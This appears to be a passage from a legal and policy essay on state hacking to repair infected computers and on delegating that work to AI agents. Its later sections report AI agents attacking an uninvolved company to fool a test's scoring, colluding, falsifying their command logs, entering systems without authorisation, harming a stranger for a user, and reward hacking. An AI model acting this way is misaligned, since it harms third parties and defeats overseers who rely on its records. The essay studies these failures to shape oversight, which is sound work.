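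However, an equipment interference warrant has to be for *obtaining* communications, other information or technical data about the equipment. The FBI's router operations would partly qualify, because agents collected evidence. Officials who only wanted to delete malware would have to rely on older powers over property. Under the Police Act 1997, a chief constable can authorise interference with property to prevent or detect serious crime, and in most cases only has to notify a judicial commissioner.

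British law therefore puts more independent scrutiny on reading a victim's computer than on changing it. That would be reasonable if privacy were the only thing at risk, but a repair can also harm a clinic by making its booking system fail, even if nobody reads the bookings.

### The judgment against general warrants

In January 2021 the English High Court limited how vaguely a hacking warrant can describe its targets. The campaign group Privacy International had challenged warrants under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets a minister authorise interference with property that the warrant specifies. The tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies had accepted very broad descriptions.

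The High Court overruled it, relying on cases from the 1760s in which judges condemned warrants that let the king's messengers decide whose papers to seize. The court reasoned that a general warrant lets the official who carries it out choose which people or property to target, a decision Parliament gave to the minister. Parliament can allow the minister to hand over that decision, but only in clear words, which the 1994 act did not contain.

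The judgment concerns that act and doesn't forbid the warrants covering many people that the 2016 act expressly allows. Its test is still useful for clean-ups. A warrant for "every router that answers this botnet's command" covers a large and unknown set of devices but leaves nothing to an officer's judgment, because the officer only has to check whether a router answers. With "every router involved in the attack", the officer would have to decide what counts as involved. Under this test, who chooses the devices matters more than how many there are, and an agent that picks its own targets would be in the same position as the king's messengers.

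### EncroChat

In spring 2020, French police collected messages from the phones of about 32,000 EncroChat users in 122 countries, although they did not suspect the users individually. EncroChat sold encrypted phones for about €1,000, plus €1,500 for six months' service, and many of its customers were drug traffickers. Its servers were in Roubaix in northern France. With a judge's authorisation, the French police worked with Dutch colleagues to send the phones a program disguised as an update. The program copied stored messages and then collected new ones for about two months.

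As with Emotet, police used the network's own update system to put their software on private devices. Legally, the operation was an ordinary search for evidence, but on a far larger scale than usual.

Most courts have accepted the results as evidence. English law has a rule that keeps intercepted messages out of trials, but in 2021 the Court of Appeal held that the program had taken the messages from the phones' storage, not from the network, so prosecutors could use them under an equipment interference warrant. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the evidence for serious crimes.

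The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2024 that a German prosecutor did not need concrete suspicion against each user to request data France already held, if German law did not require such suspicion in a comparable domestic case. It also ruled that a state that hacks phones in another EU country must notify that country, and that a criminal court must disregard evidence that is likely to weigh heavily if the defendant has no effective chance to comment on it.

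The EncroChat rulings would not much help a government defend entering thousands of victims' computers at once. The judges were mostly deciding whether to admit evidence against people accused of serious crimes, and the price and features of the phones gave police some reason to suspect anyone who bought one. Owning a Netgear router gives them no such reason. The better defence of a mass clean-up is that it takes so little from each owner, but EncroChat is no precedent for that because the police took everything.

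### What the German constitution protects

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone furthest in giving the computer itself constitutional protection. In February 2008 it struck down a law that let the domestic intelligence service of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia secretly search computers over the internet. The existing rights to privacy of the home and of telecommunications left gaps, so the court used the general right of personality to derive a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems.

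The right protects systems, such as laptops and phones, that can hold enough personal data to reveal important parts of someone's life. The state may secretly infiltrate one only if there are factual signs of a concrete danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as life, liberty or the foundations of the state. A judge must normally approve the infiltration, and the law must protect the most intimate parts of private life.

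The protection of a system's integrity matters most when officials enter a computer to repair it. The court reasoned that once an outsider can use a system's functions or storage, the main technical barrier to spying on it is gone. Officials who enter a laptop only to delete malware have also crossed that barrier, even if they read nothing else.

But the same right also supports helping the owner. In a 2021 case about police keeping software flaws secret to exploit them, the court said that the state has a duty to help protect people's systems against attacks by others. It left lawmakers a lot of freedom in how to do so, and the decision does not oblige the police to clean anybody's computer. Still, a German court weighing a clean-up would have to count the same right both for and against it, which is not true of a secret search.

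The court ruled again on state trojans, the German name for police spyware, in two decisions of June 2025. It upheld North Rhine-Westphalia's rules for using them to prevent terrorist offences. But it struck down their use to intercept communications in investigations of crimes with a maximum sentence of three years or less, because only more serious crimes justify such a deep intrusion. It also found the federal provision on secret online searches unconstitutional because lawmakers had not named telecommunications secrecy among the rights they were restricting. That provision stays in force until parliament corrects it.

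### Germany's new powers

The Bundestag passed the new law in November 2026 with the votes of the governing CDU/CSU and SPD (*Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the states, has also approved it (*Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026). It takes effect the day after its official publication. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt described it as flipping a switch from investigating attacks to repelling them (*Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, 2026).

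The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (June 2026) describes such powers most fully, though the Bundestag could still amend the draft. It would give the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police three new powers against certain computer crimes. They could forbid someone to operate a dangerous system, block or redirect its traffic, and read, delete or change data on it without the owner's knowledge.

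The third power covers only data connected with the attack, meaning malware, attack tools, their logs and traces, and data that the attack has targeted. It would probably cover settings that an attacker has altered, but probably not an unpatched flaw in a router's own software, so police could remove the malware but not fix the flaw that let it in. Police cannot use the power on a device that is vulnerable but not infected, because the danger must come from the system they enter.

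The BKA may use these powers in its existing fields of work and in three new situations. The first two are attacks on federal institutions and attacks that could affect Germany's foreign relations or defence. The third, which seems to fit Emotet, is a serious danger that Germany can avert only together with other countries, for example because it threatens the systems of very many people.

A court must approve entry in advance only if the system is private and the method could be used to collect data from it without consent. In that case, the danger must be urgent and threaten something important, such as the state's security, someone's life or many people's systems. If there is no time to ask a court, a senior official can give the order, which lapses unless a court confirms it within three days.

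The draft takes its definition of a private system almost word for word from the 2008 judgment, so many third-party computers fall outside it. A bakery's web server is excluded because it is not in private use. A home router may be excluded because it reveals too little about the household, although the draft also counts what a device can reveal through its network connections. The BKA could delete data on such machines without court approval, and the same may be true of a laptop if the method used collects no data. As in Britain, the requirement for judicial approval protects owners against snooping but hardly at all against a botched repair.

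An agent would change this, because it has to examine a computer before it can decide what to repair. On a private laptop it would therefore be collecting data, and the BKA would need the court's approval. The application must identify the connection or device and describe the type, extent and duration of the intervention. An application that left the extent to the agent's judgment would describe it poorly. Identifying each connection or device would be awkward even for a fixed command sent to many computers, since in an operation like PlugX the police learn each address only when the machine makes contact.

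Some of the criticism concerns which agency should do this work. The police union GdP (2026) expects confusion, because the Federal Police's duties are tied to places such as borders and airports, but cyberattacks usually have no clear location. The think tank interface pointed out that the government plans to give the foreign intelligence service similar powers.

The digital industry association Bitkom objects that the powers amount to "hackbacks", or counterattacks on an attacker's system. It also warns that attackers lay false trails, so countermeasures could hit uninvolved people. The warning is fair, but innocent people could be affected even when the attack is traced correctly. The draft covers whatever system the danger comes from, which will often belong to an innocent person, and it expressly allows measures that unavoidably affect third parties. This is defensible because a hijacked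 server does the same damage whoever owns it, but it would be more defensible if every such server required a court order.

A motion in the Bundestag called on the government to drop the powers and objected that only 5 percent of nearly €60 million a year would go to the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which issues warnings and advice. The new posts are also unevenly split, with 264 for the BKA and 21 for the BSI. The draft does strengthen the milder measures somewhat. Digital service providers would have to pass the BSI's warnings on to the customers concerned, and the BSI could send teams to search an important organisation's systems for intruders, but only if that organisation or an authority responsible for it asked. More money for such help would reduce the number of computers the police have to enter.

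### Searching suspects and repairing victims

The German draft requires police to undo their changes to a computer when the operation ends, so far as this is possible and does not defeat the purpose. The rule closely resembles an existing one for secret searches, and it works well for spyware on a suspect's phone. After a repair, however, undoing the changes would mean putting the weakness back, and only the exception about purpose lets police leave the repair in place. The draft also lets police forbid a hosting company from telling affected customers what happened, with no court involved for the first year. This too makes more sense for suspects than for victims.

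| | Searching a suspect's device | Repairing a victim's device |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to enter | It may contain evidence of a crime | It is harming its owner or other people |
| Data to collect | Whatever is relevant to the case | As little as the repair needs |
| What a judge most needs to check | The suspicion, and how much private life police will see | Whether the owner could do it, whether it will work and what might break |
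| What to test in the tool | Whether it records accurately | Whether the device still works afterwards |
| Secrecy | Often necessary for months | Rarely necessary once the attacker has lost control |
| When the work ends | Remove the tool and restore the device | Leave the repair in place and tell the owner how to reverse it |

Search law is still useful in a clean-up because it requires officials to name their targets and put their reasons in writing, and it keeps them out of people's files. Without those limits, officials could enter a computer to repair it and then search it for evidence. The Dutch rule that separates the hackers from the investigators partly addresses this risk. A repair statute could go further by barring officials from using anything they come across, except to find other infected machines or prevent serious harm.

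Csernatoni and Pawlak write that Europe's rules on cybersecurity and AI were written for human operators and static software. The hacking laws have the same limitation, because the Dutch inspectors approve a finished tool, and a British warrant or German court order describes an operation already planned.

Germany could correct much of this without starting again. Parliament could require a court order for every entry into a third-party computer without consent, whether or not police collect data. For large botnets, the order could identify machines by a technical test that only infected ones pass, rather than listing each device. The application would have to include test results for the repair on the same kinds of machine, and police would have to leave a working repair alone. These rules would not have stopped the Retadup clean-up. The BKA would have had to explain to a judge in January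 2021 why it needed to delay its uninstaller until April and could not use those months to tell the owners.

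## Deciding whether the authority can pass to an AI agent

Under the laws described so far, a judge, a minister, a commission or a police officer decides whether to enter a computer. They usually rely on others to do the work. FBI technicians send the commands, for example, and the French gendarmes used a private company's removal method in the PlugX clean-up. Whether an AI agent can take over some of this work depends on which decisions the law requires a person to make. Governments have more experience of handing such work to companies than to machines, and a new American programme shows how they try to keep control.

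### Private hackers under federal control

On 12 August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme in which American companies will hack foreign criminal groups for the government. The White House memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, covers surveillance operations, in which companies secretly enter systems to collect information, and effects operations, in which they manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or the data on them. The definition of effects operations is broad enough to include deleting malware from a hijacked router, though the memorandum never mentions repair.

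Two directors will run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Companies can gather information about criminals from their clients and government agencies, then propose operations. A company can act only after the directors have reviewed its proposal and approved it in writing.

To join, a company must show technical skill and a record of cyber operations, and its staff and premises must pass security checks. The government will reassess the company at least once a year. The two departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company would lose if it broke its contract.

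The memorandum permits operations against any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans or American interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under a foreign government's direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the memorandum as forbidding operations against state-associated groups, but the text excludes far fewer groups. A gang that works for Russian intelligence part of the time and for itself the rest would be a permitted target.

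The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum as written sets no limit on lesser harm, so the directors could approve an operation that took a hosting company's customers offline for two days. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* asks how the government will assess the risk of lost data, interrupted services and damage to organisations that share infrastructure with the target.

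Americans get more protection. Before approving an operation directed at an American, officials must obtain any authorisation the law requires, which may mean a court order. A company that unintentionally targets an American's computer, or goes beyond what the directors approved, must stop and notify the government. Acting on a hijacked router in Ohio would therefore presumably still require a warrant. The memorandum requires no court order if the router is in Poland, although the United States might have to answer to Poland for the effects.

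### No mention of AI agents

The memorandum does not mention AI agents. It directs the centre running the programme to use automation "to streamline Program elements", which in context most naturally means paperwork. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) reads this as encouraging automation in general, and warns that AI agents would make companies more likely to exceed the approved limits. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the text does not exclude agents, and proposes safeguards such as testing them on simulated networks.

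Every operation needs the directors' written approval, so they could refuse any plan that involves an AI agent. But they might not know that a plan involves one, because the published text doesn't require companies to disclose it, though the classified annex might. Automating the paperwork could also weaken the directors' control if they came to approve whatever the software recommended.

### Doubts about the programme

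The main legal doubt concerns 18 U.S.C. 1030, which makes it an offence to enter computers without permission. Section 1030(f) exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of an American law enforcement or intelligence agency. A president cannot change a statute by memorandum, so companies in the programme need this exemption to cover them.

No court has decided whether the exemption for agencies also covers private companies that help them. Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026) raised the problem in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, five months before the memorandum. According to ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational*, they advised companies not to rely on informal assurances that nobody would prosecute them. ComplexDiscovery adds that the wording supports either side, because Congress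 did not mention private helpers but also did not require agencies to use their own employees.

The exemption is easiest to defend if the company does exactly what officials have approved. Companies have protection only if they follow the government's directions "with no discretion", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Discretion also matters in federal contracting law. Under a 1998 statute, work is inherently governmental if it requires discretion in applying the government's authority, and federal policy reserves such work for government employees. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy therefore asks how much discretion a company will have during an operation, and who will decide when conditions change quickly.

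The memorandum is unclear about who will do the hacking. ComplexDiscovery notes that most of it describes companies conducting operations, but the clause on approvals refers to operations by the departments' own personnel. If officials send the commands themselves, most of the legal problem disappears, but the government also loses much of the extra capacity it wants.

Other critics worry about the choice of targets. Michael Garcia, a former official at the federal cybersecurity agency, wanted courts to oversee the programme, as they do when companies take down botnets. In CyberScoop's *A bold new strategy or a dangerous precedent?*, he said that pressure to identify attackers quickly could lead a company to attack a foreign government by accident. The security consultant Davi Ottenheimer objected that, under the assumption of independence, the less a company knows about a group, the easier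 it is to get an operation approved.

The main reply is that the government cannot do enough by itself. Uren (2026) writes in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea* that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups, which leaves hundreds unopposed. He finds the memorandum "unexpectedly measured" and thinks critics exaggerate the danger of escalation, since even the WannaCry and NotPetya worms caused no significant problems for the governments behind them. But he wants more oversight, because the directors have to send their annual report to only two White House officials.

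Uren is right about the shortage, but careful approval uses up some of the time that companies are supposed to save. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology doubted that the programme could be fast without interfering with the government's other operations. Robert Graham, who runs Errata Security, accepted that federal supervision would prevent indiscriminate hacking. According to CyberScoop, he also wondered whether officials would eventually tell companies to stop bothering them and do what they thought best. Officials who had to approve an AI agent's proposals all day would also be tempted to let it act without their approval.

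CSIS suggests that officials give companies a list of permitted targets, which would at least return the choice of targets to the government. It also wants Congress to give participating companies temporary legal protection. A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in July would let the president license private hackers, but *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) describes it as making no progress.

Progress on the programme has been slow. The directors cannot approve any operation until they finish the operating procedures, which were due by about 11 October. On 15 October, DiMolfetta reported that the administration was moving to appoint leaders and had not resolved how to pay or protect companies (*US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, 2026). In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey expects large companies to stay away because the risks are so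 poorly defined. The first status report is due around 8 February 2027, but the government does not have to publish it.

### When the agency runs the AI itself

Section 1030(f) is easier to apply to an AI agent that the FBI runs itself. The law punishes people and organisations, and software is neither, so the agent needs no exemption of its own. Whatever it does is the FBI's activity. If a company's staff run the agent for the FBI, the doubts about contractors apply again.

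However, the exemption covers only activity that is "lawfully authorized", so the FBI still needs a warrant or some other legal power. If the AI agent takes a step that the warrant doesn't allow, the exemption does not cover that step. Officials would rarely be prosecuted for it, because they would not have intended the unlawful entry, but that does little to help an owner who wants compensation.

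### Rules on automated official decisions

European law deals more directly with decisions by machines. Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police handle personal data, prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless an EU or national law authorises them. That law must include safeguards, at least the right to have a human intervene.

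Deleting malware from a family's router would hardly count as a significant effect, but wiping their photos surely would. The directive protects only people, so it does little for a small company whose server goes down. It also does not cover national security work. The right to human intervention does little for an owner who learns about the agent after it has finished, because an official can then restore a setting but probably not a deleted photo.

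An official's approval may not be enough to avoid rules like these. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. The case concerned the EU's general data protection law, but Article 11 has similar wording. If officials approve 99 percent of an agent's recommendations, a court could find that the agent is making the decisions.

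The same court has been stricter about how police choose whom to examine. EU law lets them screen airline passengers' records against criteria set in advance. In 2022 the court held that the requirement to set criteria in advance rules out self-learning systems that can change them without human review, and that staff must check each match individually. The ruling covers only passenger records, but an agent that works out for itself which computers belong to a botnet is open to the same objection.

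In Germany, an administrative act is a binding order or decision in an individual case. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue one entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgment. Tax assessments, which have their own rule in the tax code, are the usual example of suitable work because a computer can apply the rates to the figures.

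Police powers nearly always involve discretion. Under the draft of Germany's new cybersecurity law, police may forbid someone to operate a dangerous system but need not, so an agent could not issue that order by itself. Section 35a probably does not cover deleting malware, because the police are acting themselves rather than ordering someone else to act. Oddly, then, an agent could not order a bakery to switch off its web server, but section 35a would not prevent the agent from switching it off. The reason for the rule is that a person should weigh the individual case, and that applies at least as strongly to switching off the server.

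An Australian court took a similar view of official decisions without a statute like Germany's. A taxpayer, Pintarich, received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his tax debt. In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court held that the tax office had made no decision to waive it, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with automation. If courts applied the majority's reasoning to hacking powers, an authorisation that an agent issued alone would have no legal effect.

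### The agent as a tool

The simplest argument for delegation is that an AI agent is a tool. Police with a warrant to search a house do not need separate permission to use a crowbar. If the agent is no different, the warrant covers whatever it does while officials are using it.

Past operations give this some support. In the American PlugX operation, the FBI did not ask a judge about each computer before cleaning it. Criminal law also treats a program's acts as those of the person who released it. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread much faster than he had expected and crashed computers across the United States. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter the computers without permission, but not that he intended the damage.

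But the Morris case is about responsibility for an act, which is different from permission to do it. Suppose a warrant lets the FBI delete one malicious file, and the agent also changes the administrator's password. The FBI is responsible for the change because the agent is its tool, but no judge has approved it. Under the tool argument, officials therefore cannot blame the software, but they also gain no power beyond what the warrant gave them.

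American law on who may help with a search shows another weakness. Under 18 U.S.C. 3105, only an authorised officer may carry out a search warrant, though other people may help if the officer asks them to and is "present and acting" in the search. (Congress has since dropped the presence requirement for warrants that order communications providers to hand over data.) The rule presumably does not cover an AI agent, because software is not a person. But the rule keeps an officer in charge of the search, and that matters more when an agent chooses among repairs than when a locksmith opens one door.

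### Judgments that belong to an official

The argument against passing the authority to an AI agent begins with the requirement that the people who approve Australian and British hacking warrants judge necessity and proportionality. If an agent removes malware by restoring an old backup of a customer database, and so loses several days of orders, the agent has decided in their place that the loss was necessary and proportionate.

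This argument is too broad if it covers every choice, because officials have never made every choice in advance. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Marron v. United States* (1927) that a warrant leaves officers no discretion over what to take. But in *Dalia v. United States* (1979), it upheld a secret FBI break-in to plant a microphone in an office, even though the judge who approved the eavesdropping had not mentioned a break-in. The court reasoned that officers can generally decide how to carry out a search as long as they act reasonably.

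How officials do the work on a computer often determines what the owner loses. Editing the database and restoring the backup both remove the malware, but only restoring the backup erases those orders. It is more useful to ask whether a choice could affect the owner's data, services or privacy. An official should make any choice that could, either in the instructions or when the choice comes up. There is no good reason to require a human decision on other choices, such as the order in which the agent checks folders.

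The ability to weigh these costs well does not give an AI agent legal authority, even if it might weigh them better than a tired official. A retired judge may know more about warrants than the magistrate on duty but still cannot issue one. The magistrate holds an office, and other people can review the decision or remove the person who made it.

### Applying the arguments to the three degrees

**The agent proposes and a person acts.** The two arguments are compatible here because the official makes the judgment and the agent is a drafting tool. Existing warrants and statutes can cover this without amendment, as long as the official has enough time and information to refuse. A limit on how many proposals one official may approve in an hour would be crude but easy to check.

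**The agent acts within a list.** The tool argument succeeds if the list names the steps and the devices, or a test that identifies the devices. The KV warrants came close to providing such a list. The argument fails if the instruction is only "remove the malware", because the agent would then decide what the owner may lose.

Officials can solve much of this problem by limiting in advance the losses the agent may cause. They might let the agent delete files that the attacker planted, but make it stop and ask before it restores a backup, restarts a service or opens the owner's documents. An official would then make the important judgments without choosing each command. American law would probably allow this if the warrant contained the same limits, though no court has ruled on it. In the EU, police would need a law that expressly permits automated decisions if any step left to the agent could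 significantly affect a person.

**If the agent picks the targets and methods**, the tool argument fails, because no judge or official has approved entry into the computers it chooses. In PlugX, the judge had approved the test that identified the infected computers, so that case is not a precedent. The English High Court's objection to general warrants also applies. The August memorandum would not allow it either, because the directors must approve each operation in writing.

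Legislators could remove some of these obstacles. Germany's parliament could make an exception to section 35a, and Britain's could expressly let others choose the targets. The US Congress has less freedom, because an ordinary statute cannot override the Fourth Amendment's particularity requirement.

The discretion argument is much weaker when the agent only scans devices from outside, since officials usually need no special authority for that. An agent could choose which addresses to scan and report the infected servers it finds. A person with the legal power to authorise entry to those servers would then have to decide whether to do so.

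## Judging whether an agent is reliable enough

Even where the law would let an AI agent carry out repairs on a permitted list, a judge or commission must decide whether to trust that particular agent to do so. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the American government promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defending and disrupting networks, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. The same article warns that experts understand the failures of highly autonomous hacking agents less well than those of conventional tools.

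The approving body should test separately whether the agent can do the repair, whether it will break anything and whether it will stay within its instructions, because an agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A more capable agent can also do more harm when it goes outside its instructions.

### Can the agent do the repair?

Most public evidence of what agents can do comes from testing whether they can break into computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help, as Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) report. The simulated network was small and weakly defended. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since built harder test networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with stronger security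 controls and no planted way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team matters less for repair than for espionage, because households don't have one.

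AISI also switched off the safeguards that make the public models refuse many hacking requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of disallowed requests for help with hacking, even when users try to trick it. Officials would probably need a version without those refusals, because entering a stranger's router looks much the same whether or not a judge has approved it. They should therefore ask for results from the version they intend to use, since they can learn little about it from the public version's safety record.

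Success is less certain on real products. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones, 39 percent of hard ones and none at the highest level. A repair agent would often have an easier job, because the malware or a known weakness already provides a way in.

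The tests support a fairly narrow conclusion, that the best agents can enter an unfamiliar network and find their way around it unaided. A repair must also leave the owner's systems working, whereas an intruder can succeed even if a clinic's booking system is down the next morning. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said in November that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026).

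### Will it break anything?

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and patched 43. A patch counted only if it stopped the attack and the program still passed its tests.

Today's models would probably leave fewer than 20 flaws unpatched, but a missing patch doesn't make the owner worse off. The main worry is a patch that passes every test but breaks something the tests don't cover, and the contest's headline figures don't count such patches. The contestants also had the programs' source code and a copy they could safely break, while an agent working on a discontinued router may have neither.

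A run of outages in November 2026 showed that maintenance can go wrong even when organisations work on their own systems. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, partly because of what the company called a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. Checking the servers the day after installing the fix would not have revealed the defect. Apple blamed an internal update for its outage on 17 November.

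On the same day, the National Security Agency lost an internal network that it uses for classified communications. The agency said this happened during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that the network was among the systems that did "not come back up" as expected after being patched. Organisations had hurried to patch serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs websites around the world, after AI helped to find them in October. The two accounts are compatible, since installing patches is a kind of maintenance.

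These outages show the risk in the work that an agent would take over, but they aren't evidence that AI agents make mistakes. Microsoft said that agents had not caused its outage, and no link has been established between patching and the network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration that stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Former security officials also warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime, as DiMolfetta reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026).

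The NSA has engineers who know the network and can walk over to a machine that won't restart. An agent working remotely on a private computer loses its connection when the machine goes down, so it can't undo the mistake that caused the failure, and the owner may not know that anyone accessed the machine. Any repair that involves a restart therefore requires much stronger evidence that the agent is reliable than one that deletes a file from a running system.

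### The attack that nobody ordered

The best evidence on whether agents stay within their instructions comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. For an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs, the test's designers had unintentionally specified a weakness that could not provide a way in.

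About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart then began to exchange messages, mostly about ways to cheat, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs, but they believed that the scoring software would read the record of their work and fail them for it.

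About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, an uninvolved company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its systems. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, but OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to get around.

Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not told the agents to attack anybody. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the shared effort. Some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

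A warrant binds officials, but its wording does not by itself restrain the agent they use. Suppose a judge approves entry to 300 named routers. An agent might understand that limit and still enter a 301st device because it seems to be needed to fix the others. No official would have chosen that device, and the judge might have refused to involve its owner.

The impossible tasks are also realistic. A list of infected devices will include some that can't be repaired remotely, such as an old router whose maker never issued a patch. If officials tell an agent to fix every device on the list, the agent will be in much the same position as the agents in July.

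The agents also experimented with falsifying their own records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran. The examples they found were small, obvious tests meant to deceive the scoring software, not people. Still, a court or commission reviewing a repair afterwards would depend on the same kind of record.

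The investigation had limits. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They spent six days at the company with more than a thousand very long transcripts. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do much of the reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

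The incident does not give a failure rate either. The investigators looked at agents that had joined the message exchange, so the figure of 700 out of 1,200 cannot show how many of the tens of thousands would have misbehaved on their own. Most of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but a government would probably do that too.

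The July attack was not the only case. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered three other organisations' systems without authorisation. In August, a man asked his AI assistant to book a gym class, and it removed another person from the waiting list to move him up. The assistant helped its user by disadvantaging a stranger, and an agency should fear roughly the same behaviour from an agent whose only goal is to remove malware.

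Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, and classifies 622 as destructive and 237 as unauthorised access. The reports are unverified user posts, and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so they are useful for deciding what to test but not for estimating how often agents fail.

### How often agents cheat

Controlled tests can at least compare one model with another. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking, which means passing a task's check without doing what the user wanted, or by crossing a boundary. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok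 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

In one scenario that resembles a repair, a user asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent would have passed a test that measured only free space.

The choice of model clearly matters, but the figures are rough. Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times, and Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 percent has a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The company funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. None of its scenarios involves repairing a stranger's infected computer, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8 percent does not predict how often it would misbehave when doing so.

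Models also rank differently depending on which risk is measured. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, so officials who chose a model only for its low cheating rate might get one that an attacker could take over more easily.

Cheating undermines the evidence about ability as well. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's study of hacking tasks tried to get round the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A high score may therefore mean that a model found a shortcut. Efroni points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) that evaluators usually rely on people or other AI models to spot this, and both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known shortcuts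 in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. AISI has also found that newer models are becoming harder to oversee.

When many agents run at once, they can also learn bad habits from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In the first round, when agents could not see each other's work, 33 percent cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

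If a hundred agents are cleaning web servers and sharing notes, one might discover that deleting a whole website makes the malware scan come back clean. If the scan is the only check, the others may do the same before an official notices, and a hundred businesses could lose their sites in one afternoon.

### The case for ordinary security controls

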